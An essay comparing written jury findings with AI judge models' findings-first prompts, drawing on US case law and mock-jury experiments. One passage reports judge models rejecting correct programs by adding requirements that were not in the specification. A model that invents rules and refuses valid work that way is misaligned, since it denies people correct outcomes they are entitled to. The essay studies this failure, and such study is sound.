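# Requiring findings before conclusions as a check on inconsistent AI verdicts

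## Findings, verdicts and the ways they can conflict

Asking for written findings of fact as well as a conclusion is an old practice in jury trials and now a common instruction to AI models. People use language models to judge legal claims, computer code, factual statements and other models' answers, and sometimes a model reaches a conclusion that its own stated reasons rule out. Having the model state its reasons first might make that rarer.

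A shop grants a refund only if the customer bought the item within 30 days, has not opened it and has a receipt. A model reads a customer's request and writes that the first two conditions are met and the

third is not, but then writes "refund due".

Each of the three answers is a *finding*, a stated answer to one question of fact on which the outcome depends. The *rule*, written *R*, is the shop's policy, which fixes an outcome for every combination of answers. The *verdict* is the final conclusion. Here *R*(yes, yes, no) = no refund, but the model's verdict was "refund due". A *contradiction* is a verdict that differs from what the same decision-maker's findings imply under the stated rule.

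Under that definition, a verdict can contradict the findings and still be right. Suppose the receipt was in the envelope and the model overlooked it. "Refund due" is then the right outcome, but it still contradicts the model's findings. A contradiction does mean there is an error somewhere. True findings and the shop's rule would together give the right verdict, so either a finding is false or the verdict is wrong. Anyone can tell this from the written answer alone, without contacting the customer.

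How often verdicts contradict findings depends partly on the rule that connects them. Three yes/no questions have eight possible sets of answers, and only one of those sets qualifies for a refund. If requests were spread evenly across the eight, a model that always wrote "refund due" would contradict its findings in seven cases out of eight, while a model that always wrote "no refund" would do so in only one out of eight, even though both would be ignoring their findings. A low contradiction rate can therefore come from a habit of refusing refunds.

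### Five different faults

In the refund case, the findings imply a different verdict from the one given, which is the fault discussed here. Four other faults are similar, and a study that doesn't distinguish between all five will be hard to interpret.

Findings can conflict with one another. A model might write that the seal is intact and also that the customer has used half the contents. Judge Nelson (2003) describes a real instance in *Wei Zhang v. American Gem Seafoods, Inc*, an employment case before the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. The jury put the lost wages of the employee, Zhang, at $86,000 but found that the employer had wilfully withheld $87,500 of them, which is more than the total. The trial judge noticed at once, and Zhang agreed to reduce the larger figure to $86,000.

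Findings can also be too vague to settle the verdict. "The customer has some paperwork" doesn't establish whether the customer has a receipt, and neither does leaving the receipt out of the findings. How much the vagueness matters depends on the rule and the other findings. If the model had clearly found that the customer opened the item, the verdict would be "no refund" with or without a receipt.

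A finding can also fit the verdict and be false. If the model writes "receipt, no" and then "no refund" while the receipt is in the envelope, the verdict follows from the finding, but the customer is wrongly refused. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, studied such errors by asking five models whether programs met their written requirements. They sorted 4,190 explanations in which a model had rejected a correct program. In 48% of them, the model claimed in broad terms that the logic was wrong, often without a testable counterexample. In another 14%, it had added a requirement that wasn't in the written ones. These cases are hard to classify because the rejection follows from the invented rule but may well conflict with the stated one, so the definition of a contradiction has to name the stated rule.

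Finally, a verdict can change between runs. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, sent identical prompts to one model, gpt-oss-120b, through two hosting services and got different verdicts on 62 of 279 factual claims, or 22%. The model was set to take its most likely next word every time, so random sampling does not explain the differences. This instability is a serious problem for anyone relying on the verdicts, but it is different from a verdict conflicting with its own findings, since each of two opposite verdicts might still follow from the findings written beside it.

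Jin and Chen checked for these faults separately. They used a second model, GPT-4o, as an *auditor*, meaning a person or model that checks whether an explanation supports the verdict attached to it. They told it to label each pair of verdict and explanation as consistent, contradictory or unclear, without judging the code. In a separate check on the programs with known bugs, GPT-4o compared the explanation with the actual bug, and an explanation that passes the first check can fail this one.

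### Three jury formats and their AI counterparts

*Choosing the Right Verdict Form*, a guide from the law firm WilmerHale, describes three basic formats for civil jury verdicts in the United States. In a *general verdict*, the jury applies the law to the facts and finds for one side. In a *special verdict*, the jury makes only written findings of fact, and the court uses them to determine who wins. In a *general verdict with questions*, the jury finds for one side and also answers written questions of fact.

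Each has a counterpart in the way people set up AI models.

| Jury format | AI counterpart | Source of the bottom line |
|---|---|---|
| General verdict | The model writes a verdict only | Jury; model |
| General verdict with questions | The model writes a verdict and its findings or explanation, in either order | Jury; model |
| Special verdict | The model writes findings only, and a fixed rule outside the model gives a *computed verdict* | Court; fixed rule |

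The middle row covers two formats. In a *findings-first* format, the model writes its findings or explanation and then its verdict, and in a *verdict-first* format it writes the verdict first. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 49. Special Verdict; General Verdict and Questions*, which has the same wording as the federal rule, requires the jury both to render a general verdict and to answer the questions, but does not specify which comes first.

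A model that writes findings and then a verdict has returned a general verdict with questions, because it states the outcome itself. A special verdict also puts findings before the outcome, but the findings-first model writes both, so it can still write "refund due" under "receipt, no". WilmerHale's *What do you do with an inconsistent jury verdict* (2014) notes that courts and litigators often confuse the two forms. The Ninth Circuit has used two tests to tell them apart, as Plaintiff Magazine's *Self-inflicted errors on the verdict form can torpedo your verdict* explains. In *Floyd v. Laws* (1991), the court treated a form as a special verdict if the trial judge had called it one. In the *Zhang* case, it looked at who states the ultimate legal result. The second test is the useful one for AI, because a developer's name for the prompt doesn't change who writes the verdict.

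The developer could create the counterpart of a special verdict by having the model stop after "yes, yes, no" and letting a line of code grant a refund only if all three answers are yes. The refund contradiction then cannot arise, because the model no longer states a conclusion that could conflict with its findings. All the other faults remain, so a false "no" on the receipt still causes a wrongful refusal.

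Vague findings cause more trouble in this format because no one downstream can guess what the model meant. Minnesota's statute, in the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Verdict, General and Special* (2013), requires a jury's special verdict to present the facts so that "nothing remains to the court but to draw from them conclusions of law". Under the less strict federal rule, the judge may make a missing finding if the issue never went to the jury and no party asked for it to. Code that encounters an empty receipt field can't supply the missing finding unless a programmer anticipated the case.

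For a general verdict with questions, the federal *Rule 49* gives the court one set of options when the answers conflict with the verdict and another when they also conflict with one another.

### How a language model writes a verdict

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the step repeats. In a findings-first format, the verdict comes from P(verdict | request, findings), the probability of each verdict given the request and the findings already written. In a verdict-first format, the verdict comes from P(verdict | request), and the findings then come from P(findings | request, verdict). The order would make no difference if the model's probabilities were perfectly coherent, because multiplying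 the probabilities from the two steps would give the same result either way. Training does not guarantee that coherence, so the effect of order has to be tested by experiment.

Earlier text can strongly influence later text. Xu had gpt-oss-120b write its reasoning and then one of four verdict labels, and recorded the probability of the chosen label. Across 279 responses, the median was 1.000 and the lowest value was 0.99998. Xu concludes that the reasoning had already settled the verdict and the label only restated it. But findings can strongly influence a verdict without the model applying the rule. No step compares "yes, yes, no" with the shop's policy, and the error may come before the verdict line, in a sentence such as "the customer therefore meets our conditions".

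A *judge model* is a language model used to assess a text, a claim, a piece of code or a case. Many judge models are now also *reasoning models*, which write out their working before the answer that the user sees. The software developer Armin Ronacher points out that this private thinking is just text that the model has learned to write into a scratchpad. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, it may run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, and developers can see at most a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which a different model writes the summary and newer models return no thinking text by default. Developers cannot switch thinking off on several of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, though the model may skip it on a simple request.

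Private reasoning complicates any experiment on the order of findings and verdicts. A reasoning model told to put its verdict first will do so in the visible answer, but it may already have gone through the 30 days, the seal and the receipt in thousands of private tokens. An auditor has a related difficulty, because it can check only the visible findings, and these need not match the ones in the private text.

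### Free-form explanations and separate findings

Most machine-learning studies of judge models require only a free-form explanation, not separate findings on each element of a rule. *TrustJudge* (2025) is typical. Its judge prompt tells the model to compare two answers, provide "a short explanation", and then write a letter for the better answer or for a tie. Prompts in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) follow the same pattern, and one also has the model write its own answer to the question before judging the others. These formats put findings first only in a loose sense, because "better" is not a rule with elements. Nothing in the explanation strictly implies a verdict, so an auditor has to judge whether the explanation supports the verdict.

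Jin and Chen's prompts reverse this order, asking for a yes or no first and an explanation after it. The longest prompt asks for an explanation only if the answer is no, so a yes comes with no explanation that it could contradict.

Xu's experiments come closer to separate findings. In one condition, the judge model first lists the evidence for and against a claim, then writes a verdict with that list in view. The available verdicts include "conflicting", for claims with material evidence on both sides. A model that lists evidence on both sides and then writes "refutes" looks very much like the model in the refund case. But listing evidence on both sides is not quite the same as finding that both sides are material, because a model could reasonably list a weak item and then discount it.

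*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) includes an exception to the usual free-form approach, a legal test on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. For each allegation that could be decided, the system drafted an outcome (upheld, dismissed or partially upheld) and a justification that had to connect the facts to the legal provision and show why its conditions were or were not met. This is much closer to findings on each element, but it was also a general verdict with questions because the draft included the outcome.

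An explanation that leaves out some of the findings can mislead people even when it is consistent with the verdict. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied systems in which exact rules make the decision and a model only explains it. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. The model's explanation mentioned only the assets. This was true and justified the refusal, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would be refused because of the home. Among refusals with more than one ground, 17,859 explanations gave at least one true ground in full. In 37% of these, changing the facts that the explanation cited could not have reversed the decision. Asking the models to list every rule behind the refusal helped every open model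 that had room to improve.

A form with one line per condition would have included an entry for the home, and it would have given an auditor or a program specific findings to compare with the verdict. A free-form explanation of a refusal can leave out most of the conditions and still be consistent with the refusal. A low contradiction rate for such explanations is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do if it had to address every condition in the rule.

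## What courts do when findings contradict a verdict

American civil courts have long used forms with a separate entry for each question of fact, so they have had to decide what to do when the entries and the verdict disagree. For federal courts, most of the rules on this are in *Rule 49* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Part (a) covers special verdicts, and part (b) covers general verdicts with questions.

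### Rule 49 step by step

Under part (a), the judge can ask the jury yes-or-no or other short-answer questions, give it a form listing the findings the evidence might support, or use another method. The judge then applies the law to the jury's findings and enters *judgment*, the court's official decision.

If the form leaves out an issue and no party asks for it before the jury leaves to deliberate, the judge may supply the finding. If the judge makes none, *Rule 49* treats the judge as having made one that agrees with the judgment. The shop would be doing the same if it granted a refund, later noticed that the receipt line was blank, and filled in "yes" because the customer got the money. Because such a finding is derived from the outcome, it can't contradict the outcome or provide evidence that it was right.

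Part (a) has no instructions for findings that conflict with one another. Most courts give the judge the same options as under part (b), according to WilmerHale. But the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held in 1978 that a judge could not send such findings back to the jury, because part (a) doesn't provide for it. A judge cannot enter judgment on findings that can't be reconciled (*Bernardini v. Rederi A/B Saturnus*).

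Part (b) is more explicit. What the judge can do depends on where the conflict is:

- If the verdict and the answers agree, the judge must enter judgment on them.
- If the answers agree with one another but at least one conflicts with the verdict, the judge may enter judgment according to the answers, tell the jury to reconsider both the answers and the verdict, or order a new trial.
- If the answers conflict with one another and at least one also conflicts with the verdict, the judge may not enter judgment at all. The jury must reconsider, or there must be a new trial.

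If a jury answered "yes, yes, no" to the shop's three questions and then wrote "refund due", it would be in the middle situation, and the judge could refuse the refund. If the jury had also written that the seal was intact and that the customer had used half the contents, the findings would contradict each other, and the judge could not apply the policy to them.

Neither list of remedies allows the judge to enter judgment on the general verdict and disregard the answers that conflict with it.

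### Why the findings win

Findings took priority over verdicts before *Rule 49*, which dates from the 1930s. In 1892, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Larkin v. Upton*, a dispute over a mining claim, treated it as settled that findings control a general verdict when the two are irreconcilable. The Court applied the same principle in *Walker v. New Mexico & Southern Pacific R. Co.* in 1897. A. C. Walker had sued a railroad for flooding his land by blocking a natural watercourse. The jury found against the railroad and set the damages at $9,212.50, but it also answered some questions of fact. The trial judge decided that, on those answers, the railroad should win, and entered judgment for it. The Supreme Court held that a territory's legislature could give judges the power to override a verdict in this way.

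The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution bars federal courts from re-examining a fact tried by a jury, except according to the rules of the common law. A judge who lets a jury's specific findings control its general conclusion may therefore appear to be overruling the jury. The standard reply is that the judge is not re-examining any facts, because the jury made the findings. This reply comes from a treatise by the commentator Moore, which two dissenting justices quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gallick v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co.* (1963).

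That reply depends on how American courts divide the work between judge and jury. Edson Sunderland, a law professor, argued in 1920 that a general verdict combines the facts, the law, and the application of the law to the facts. Jurors can contribute the facts, but they get the law from the judge, so Sunderland called them "second-hand dealers in law". The Second Circuit quoted the phrase, along with several pages of his article, in *Skidmore v. Baltimore & OR Co* (1948). When findings and verdict conflict, the judge can therefore keep the jury's findings and redo the legal part, which the judge is trained for. This doesn't require anyone to show that juries' findings are true more often than their verdicts.

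A language model has no such division of labour, because the same model reads the request, fills in the receipt line and writes the verdict. It could well be worse at answering a narrow question about one document than at making an overall judgment. The courts' reason for letting findings override a verdict therefore doesn't carry over, and a developer who wants the same rule needs evidence that the model's findings are more accurate than its verdicts.

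### The duty to reconcile

A judge must find a real conflict before applying any remedy, and the threshold for finding one is high. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Atlantic & Gulf Stevedores, Inc. v. Ellerman Lines, Ltd* (1962), a dock worker, Leighton Beard, lost a leg when the steel bands on a bale of burlap broke and the bale fell. The jury found that the shipowners had been negligent, but that their fault did not arise from any failure by Beard's employer, the unloading company, to do its work as the contract required.

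The appeals court thought the company had to be liable too, because if the shipowners were careless to let Beard work in an unsafe place, the company was just as careless to unload there. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because the jury might have blamed the shipowners only for defective bands, which were not the company's responsibility. It said a court must adopt a view of the case that makes the jury's answers consistent if there is one, since searching for an inconsistent view would conflict with the Seventh Amendment. Two dissenters objected that the trial judge had submitted the condition of the bands to the jury only on the question of whether the ship was seaworthy, which is separate from negligence. If they were right, the Court reconciled the answers using a theory the jury had never considered.

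The Court went further a year later in *Gallick*. A railroad foreman in Cleveland was working near a stagnant pool full of dead rats and pigeons when an insect bit him. The wound became infected and he eventually lost both legs. The trial court used Ohio's form of special verdict, with about two dozen questions and no general verdict. The jury found that the railroad had been negligent in leaving the pool there, but answered "no" when asked whether the railroad had any reason to anticipate that the pool "would or might probably result in a mishap or an injury". Under the federal statute, negligence requires reasonably foreseeable harm, so the two answers seem to contradict each other.

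The majority let the foreman keep his damages because it saw two ways to reconcile the jury's findings with the verdict. The trial judge's instructions had distinguished an "insect bite" from an "injury", so the jurors might have meant that the railroad should have foreseen a bite but not an injury from one. Or they might have thought the question was about past incidents at the pool, of which there were none.

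Three justices thought the answers were inconsistent. Two of them, Stewart and Goldberg, called the majority's reading a "Procrustean exercise" and pointed out that the answers could just as easily be reconciled in the railroad's favor. The jury had been unable to agree on whether the railroad provided a reasonably safe place to work, which could support reading the negligence answer narrowly to match the answer on foreseeability. The two justices also argued that the duty to reconcile answers developed in cases with a general verdict, where its purpose was to save that verdict, and this case had no general verdict.

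The dissenters seem to have the stronger argument about what the words meant. But the majority's approach is easier to understand as a rule about when to disturb a jury's verdict than as a theory of what jurors think, since the jurors have gone home and a new trial is expensive. WilmerHale quotes a 1969 decision in which the appeals court for the Second Circuit said openly that a general verdict stands so long as the jury "might" have had consistent grounds for it, even if it is highly probable that the findings leave no logical basis for the verdict.

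Courts find a jury's answers inconsistent only when no reasonable reading can reconcile them, which is a much stricter test than an ordinary reader would apply. An auditor who read an AI model's explanations as generously as the majority read the jury's answers in *Gallick* would report very few contradictions. Developers also need this generosity less than courts do, since they can usually send a conflicting answer back to the model for another attempt.

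### A conflict that no one could reconcile

Some answers are beyond rescue. Melanie Brown's car was hit by one driven by Robert Kozak, who said that an unknown driver had cut in and forced him across the road. Brown was too late to sue Kozak and claimed instead on her own insurance, which covered the unknown driver's fault but, as the case then stood, not Kozak's. The Ohio Court of Appeals' *Brown v. Kozak* (2024) sets out what the jury answered:

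| Question | Unknown driver | Kozak |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the negligence cause Brown's injury? | No | Yes |
| Share of the negligence | 20% | 80% |

The jury returned a general verdict for the insurer. The appeals court held that the jury could not find that the unknown driver caused none of the injury and also assign that driver 20% of the fault. The state's supreme court had earlier called it illogical to let a juror assign fault to someone after finding that the person's negligence had caused nothing. The trial judge should have sent the jury back or ordered a new trial, and the appeals court reversed the judgment.

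The Ohio Court of Appeals also said that the general verdict conflicted with the 20% answer, because that answer would make the unknown driver partly liable. This conflict is less clear-cut than the one between the two findings, because the form told the jurors to stop and find for the insurer if Kozak's share was above 50%, and they did. The verdict was therefore consistent with the percentages under the form's rule, though not under the appeals court's view of liability. Brown had also challenged that instruction, but the court had already decided to reverse and didn't rule on it.

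The form helped to create the problem by requiring two percentages that added up to 100, even after the jury had found that one driver's negligence caused nothing. The only consistent answer was 0 and 100. A form that skipped the percentages after a "no" on causation would have made this conflict impossible.

Inconsistency was only part of the reason for the reversal in *Brown*. Brown's lawyer had failed to object at trial, so the appeals court could step in only for "plain error", which in civil cases it reserves for extremely rare circumstances. The court also relied on missing signatures. At least six of the eight jurors had to agree on each answer and sign it. Six signed the general verdict, but nobody signed any of the answers, so the court could not tell how many jurors had agreed with them.

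### The argument over general verdicts

A general verdict alone from the same jury would have shown none of this, and lawyers have argued for more than a century about whether that is a defect or an advantage. In *Skidmore*, a railroad challenged a $30,000 verdict for an injured worker on the ground that the trial judge had refused to ask for a special verdict. The appeals court held that the judge was free to decide which kind to use, but Judge Jerome Frank used the opinion to criticize the general verdict at length, relying mainly on Sunderland.

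Sunderland complained that if a jury gets the facts, the law or its application wrong, nobody can find out. The verdict is a single word or a sum of money, and the law presumes it is right. A trial record has to be free of legal error to survive an appeal, and Sunderland thought general verdicts achieved this "only by concealing, not by excluding mistakes". Frank added that jurors often can't follow the instructions. He quoted another judge's report that, according to people who had interviewed jurors in scores of trials, juries returning general verdicts often hadn't considered the main issues at all.

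Defenders of the general verdict did not necessarily deny this. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore thought that rules are bound to produce unjust results in some cases, and that a jury deciding in private could adjust the rule to the case without anyone having to admit it. On that view, a verdict that doesn't follow from the facts under the stated rule can be the system working as intended. Frank answered that jurors who don't understand a rule can't be deliberately correcting it. That is a good answer for many cases, but not for those in which the jurors understood the rule and disliked it.

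Other critics disliked the questions because they produced conflicts. Kinsley (2024), in *Avoiding Pitfalls of Special Interrogatories*, quotes a 1967 article that called the general verdict with questions "nothing but trouble" because the verdict and the answers were so likely to conflict and cancel each other out. An older law review article, *Special Verdicts*, cites a court that faced inconsistent findings and remarked that it would have been simpler to leave the whole case to the jury for a general verdict. Indiana has abolished special verdicts and questions to the jury, while Wisconsin makes the special verdict the default. When Alabama adopted its version of the federal rule in 1973, the drafting committee wrote in comments published by the Alabama Judicial System that opinion on the federal rule's value was not unanimous, and it discouraged anything but a general verdict in routine,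 simple cases.

Texas moved from narrow jury questions to broad ones. In 1948, Frank described its special-verdict practice as one of the two most effective in the country and a likely model for the federal rule. Texas judges then split a negligence claim into many small questions. They might ask separately about a driver's speed, lookout and braking, and follow each with a question about whether it caused the accident. In 1973 the state's supreme court allowed broader questions, and in 1988 it made them the norm. The current rule, as Kinsley quotes it, requires judges to use "broad-form questions" whenever feasible. A typical one asks whether a person's negligence caused the accident, which combines two of the questions in *Brown*.

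That sentence of the Texas rule gives no reason for the change. Conflicting jury answers are plausibly part of the reason, since every extra question is another chance for a conflict, and WilmerHale warns lawyers that very detailed forms can confuse jurors and lead to inconsistency. But long, technical forms also caused arguments over the wording of each question, among other problems, and those could have been reason enough. The history is therefore weak evidence about how often narrow questions produced contradictions.

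### Revealing contradictions and preventing them

Asking jurors one broad question instead of two prevents conflicting answers on the form, but their reasoning may still be inconsistent. If they are confused about causation, nobody will see it. The whole legal record is ambiguous in the same way, because written findings could reduce wrong verdicts by making jurors think more carefully, and could also make the remaining errors visible.

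Sunderland wrote that a special verdict "compels detailed consideration", which reduces the chance of error, and that it lets everyone see what the jury has done. Judge Learned Hand, who agreed with the result in *Skidmore*, stressed the second benefit. He wanted judges to ask for special verdicts more often, even though a special verdict given alongside a general one would often expose the general verdict to defeat by showing how irrational the jurors' thinking had been.

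Suppose that in 1,000 trials with plain general verdicts, 100 juries reach a verdict that conflicts with what they believe about the facts. No contradictions are recorded, because there are no findings to compare with the verdicts. Now suppose that written questions lead 50 of these juries to a verdict that matches their beliefs, while the other 50 give answers that contradict their verdicts. Recorded contradictions rise from zero to 50, although the true number has fallen from 100 to 50. Someone who looked only at the record would conclude that written questions cause contradictions.

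The opposite mistake is also possible. Frank conceded that in a fairly simple case, a jury could still foresee which answers would produce a judgment for its preferred side and shape its answers to fit. If all 100 juries did this, their verdicts would be as bad as before, but their false findings would all pass a consistency check.

Reported cases are also a poor sample of the contradictions that appear on paper. A basic search finds hundreds of federal cases on inconsistent verdicts, according to WilmerHale, but there is no count of the trials in which a jury answered questions consistently. Many courts ignore an inconsistency unless a lawyer objects before the jury leaves. In a 2023 Illinois case that Kinsley describes, the judge apparently failed to notice the conflict, and the plaintiffs first raised it 15 days after the verdict. Courts also have a duty to reconcile a jury's answers,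 so cases like *Gallick* are not counted as contradictions. Reported cases therefore can't show whether findings prevent contradictions, and a comparison has to come from experiments in which similar jurors decide the same case with and without the questions.

### Why criminal courts tolerate inconsistency

Criminal juries in the United States usually say only "guilty" or "not guilty" on each charge, so inconsistencies in criminal cases are mostly between one verdict and another, not between written findings and a verdict. The law is far more relaxed about these. In *Dunn v. United States* (1932), a jury convicted a man of maintaining a nuisance by keeping liquor for sale but acquitted him of possessing it and of selling it. The Supreme Court let the conviction stand, holding that verdicts on separate charges don't have to be consistent.

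The Court reaffirmed this in *United States v. Powell* (1984), where a jury had convicted a woman of using a telephone to help commit drug offences but acquitted her of the offences themselves. One verdict had to be wrong, but the Court saw no way to know which. The jurors might have believed her guilty of everything and shown mercy on the more serious charges. Since the government can't appeal an acquittal, letting her use hers to overturn the conviction would mean correcting the error only in the defendant's favour. She could still argue that the evidence was insufficient for the conviction, and the Court considered that protection enough.

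A Georgia jury found Damian McElrath not guilty by reason of insanity on one murder charge and "guilty but mentally ill" on another, both for killing his mother. Georgia's supreme court threw out both verdicts because they required contradictory conclusions about his state of mind. In *McElrath v. Georgia* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the acquittal had to stand and that Georgia could not try him on that charge again. A judge in a civil case would have had to resolve the conflict, but in a criminal case the ban on trying someone twice takes priority over consistency.

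Courts are also reluctant to ask criminal juries for findings at all. Sood explains in *What's So Special About General Verdicts?* that courts prefer general verdicts because they protect the jury's freedom to decide, including its power to acquit in defiance of the law. No absolute rule forbids special verdicts in criminal trials, as Curci points out in *Twelve Angrier Men* (2019), and they can sometimes help the accused. In one case Curci discusses, the defendant asked that the jury answer extra questions, and the court refused.

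The best-known statement of the worry is *United States v. Spock* (1969). A jury had convicted the paediatrician Benjamin Spock and others of conspiring to encourage resistance to the military draft, and the judge had also made it answer ten yes-or-no questions. The appeals court thought the questions could steer jurors towards guilt. A juror inclined to acquit may find each question, taken separately, hard to answer in the defendant's favour, and so arrive step by step at a conviction they would have resisted when looking at the case as a whole.

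If the court in *Spock* was right, answering questions in sequence brings the verdict into line with the findings, which is close to what people hope for from a findings-first format. The court objected because a criminal jury has a right to its overall judgment, but nobody thinks that a model assessing refund requests has a similar right. A developer has a different reason to be careful. If early answers influence the verdict, a false early answer can turn a verdict that would have been right into a wrong one that agrees with the findings. *Spock* doesn't show how strong this influence is, because the court reasoned about how jurors behave without measuring it.

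### Judges and officials who decide alone

Unlike a model, a jury is a group. In Ohio, where only three-quarters of a civil jury must agree, six jurors could answer a question about negligence and a partly different six could answer the next one about causation. The answers might then clash without any juror being inconsistent. A decision by the Supreme Court of Ohio (2024) rules this out in many negligence cases. According to the law firm Marshall Dennehey (2024), when a form separates the elements of negligence into sequential questions, the same three-quarters of the jurors must agree on all of them. The answers in *Brown* were unsigned, so nobody could check whether the same jurors had agreed on each one.

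A model writing a single response is more like a judge sitting without a jury. Rule 52(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires such a judge to find the facts specifically and to state conclusions of law separately. In *United States v. Forness* (1942), Frank wrote that a judge's strong impression of the facts may give way when the judge tries to write it down. This is direct testimony that writing findings can prevent an error by changing the decision, as well as expose one, but it comes from one judge who was already enthusiastic about the practice.

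Frank also took seriously the objection that a trial judge reacts to the witnesses as a whole, and that breaking this reaction into findings and conclusions is artificial. Experienced judges can notice things they can't put into words. If so, an overall conclusion might be more reliable than the findings written to explain it, and a conflict between them would be a reason to doubt the findings. In *Skidmore*, Frank favored written findings for judges on balance, but he didn't claim to have refuted the objection.

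Rule 52(a) also doesn't require the judge to write the findings first. *Skidmore* describes a typical trial without a jury, in which the judge announces a conclusion and only afterwards files the findings that support it. The Supreme Court accepted a more extreme version in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), where the judge had announced who won and then asked the winner's lawyer to draft the findings. The Court criticised judges who adopt such drafts word for word, but held that the findings still counted as the judge's own. A verdict-first model does something similar when it writes an explanation for a verdict it has already written.

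Government agencies have a comparable duty in some states. In *Topanga Association for a Scenic Community v. County of Los Angeles* (1974), residents challenged a zoning exception for a mobile home park. California's supreme court held that an agency granting an exception must write findings that bridge the gap between the raw evidence and its decision. One of its reasons was that this duty makes an agency less likely to leap from evidence to conclusion. The zoning authorities had written a good deal about the project's merits but had not compared the site with neighbouring land. The law allowed an exception only if the site was at a special disadvantage, so their findings could all have been true without showing that the exception was lawful.

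An official deciding a claim for disability benefits has to assess how much work the applicant can still do, which depends partly on whether the official believes what the applicant says about pain and other symptoms. In *Bjornson v. Astrue* (2012), the written decision included a passage, common in such decisions at the time, saying that the applicant's statements were not credible to the extent that they conflicted with the assessment of ability to work. Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit objected that this was backwards. The passage implied that the official had first settled the applicant's ability to work and then used it to decide whether to believe the applicant, when the official was supposed to decide credibility first and use it in assessing ability to work.

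A credibility finding of this kind always agrees with the conclusion, because the conclusion defines it, so an auditor checking for contradictions would find none. Where the passage appears in the decision also matters little. Later in 2012, the same court held in *Filus v. Astrue* that the stock wording could be harmless if the official had given adequate reasons elsewhere in the decision. The official needed grounds for disbelieving the applicant that didn't come from the conclusion itself.

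## Experiments with jurors and judges

Psychologists have run a few experiments in which similar people decide the same case with and without written questions. They mostly recorded who won, how much the winner got and how well people understood the law. One of the results below allows a rough estimate of the number of contradictions, though none is a direct count.

### One defamation case, four verdict formats

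*Diverging Decisions?* (Burd, Hans, Phalen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiments. In the first, 267 mock jurors each read a summary of a civil case online and decided it alone. A maid was suing her former employer for defamation. He had implied that she stole an expensive piece of jewellery, which later turned up in his home, and she said he had repeated the allegation to a country club that might have hired her.

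The researchers randomly assigned each juror to one of four formats. One group gave a general verdict. Another gave a special verdict by answering four questions. The first three were whether the maid had proved that the employer made a defamatory statement about her, that it injured her, and that he made it with malice or reckless disregard for her interests. The fourth was whether he had proved that the statement was true. She won only if the juror answered yes to the first three and no to the fourth. The other two groups gave a general verdict and also wrote down the legal and factual support for each side, one group before the verdict and the other after it.

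Of the 71 jurors who gave a special verdict, 27 (38%) gave the four answers the maid needed to win. Across all four groups, about 66% of jurors found for her, so the share in the other three groups must have been about 76%. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the jurors' moods and their impressions of the two sides.

Because the assignment was random, the groups probably held similar beliefs about the evidence. If the form recorded those beliefs accurately, only about 38% of jurors thought the maid had proved everything she needed to, yet about 76% found for her when they could state the outcome themselves. At least 38% of jurors in that group would then have returned a verdict that their own view of the facts didn't support.

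That estimate could well be too high, because the form may have changed the jurors' beliefs as well as recorded them. A juror who has to say whether the maid proved malice may think harder about malice. A single mistaken answer on the four-question form would also lose the maid the case. If jurors answered 5% of the questions by mistake, a juror who sided with her on all four would still find against her almost one time in five.

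The individual answers suggest that some jurors didn't intend the result. Fifteen of the 71 answered three questions in the maid's favour and one against her. Eight of these jurors didn't think she had proved malice, and six thought her employer had proved that the statement was true. Some of the fifteen may have believed they were finding for her.

In a few sets, the answers also conflicted with each other. Four jurors said that the maid had not proved a defamatory statement but had proved that the defamatory statement injured her. A judge as generous as the majority in *Gallick* could reconcile these two answers by supposing that the defendant's words hurt her without being defamatory.

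### Juries that deliberated

The second experiment added deliberation in small groups, after participants had listened over Zoom to a mock trial of the same dispute that lasted about 75 minutes. The abstract lists 292 participants, but after exclusions the analysis covers 220 people in 49 juries. Twenty-two juries gave a general verdict. The other 27 answered the four questions and recorded the vote, the evidence they had relied on and their reasons for each one, much as Spanish juries do.

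Before deliberating, 43% of jurors in the general-verdict group and 48% of those in the group given questions favoured the employer. After deliberating, 25 of the 27 juries given questions gave answers that meant the employer won. Of the juries asked for a general verdict, nine found for the employer, five for the maid, and eight could not agree within 30 minutes.

Part of this difference comes from the voting rules. A general verdict had to be unanimous, while a majority could answer each question, so only juries giving a general verdict could deadlock. Among the juries that did not deadlock, the employer won 64% of the time with a general verdict and 93% with the questions. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the 95% confidence interval for its size just includes no effect. With only 41 juries in this comparison, the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect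 is.

Juries also had trouble following the form. They were supposed to skip the remaining questions if they answered "no" to the first. Ten juries answered "yes" to it, but 14 answered the fourth question, so at least four answered questions they should have skipped. Surplus answers like these caused the problem in *Brown*.

Jurors who had used the questions were more confident in their group's verdict. The experiment can't show whether that confidence was justified, because the researchers chose an ambiguous case with no correct answer.

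Written questions can also work against the defendant. MLRC (1988), a bulletin for lawyers who defend libel cases, describes interviews with a real jury, at least half of whom at first favoured the defendant. They worked carefully through the judge's instructions and a special verdict form, concluded unanimously that the law required them to find for the plaintiff, and awarded $1.25 million. The jurors seem to have followed the steps faithfully to an outcome they hadn't wanted, which is what the court in *Spock* feared. An appeals court later held that the verdict was legally wrong, and according to the bulletin, parts of the judge's instructions had misled the jury.

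### When jurors can see where the answers lead

The 2025 experiments used a trial case from a 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Wiggins and Steven Breckler, which had a different result. Mock jurors in the 1990 experiment watched a video of the trial and gave either a general or a special verdict. The two groups found for the plaintiff at similar rates, but jurors who gave a special verdict awarded her more compensation.

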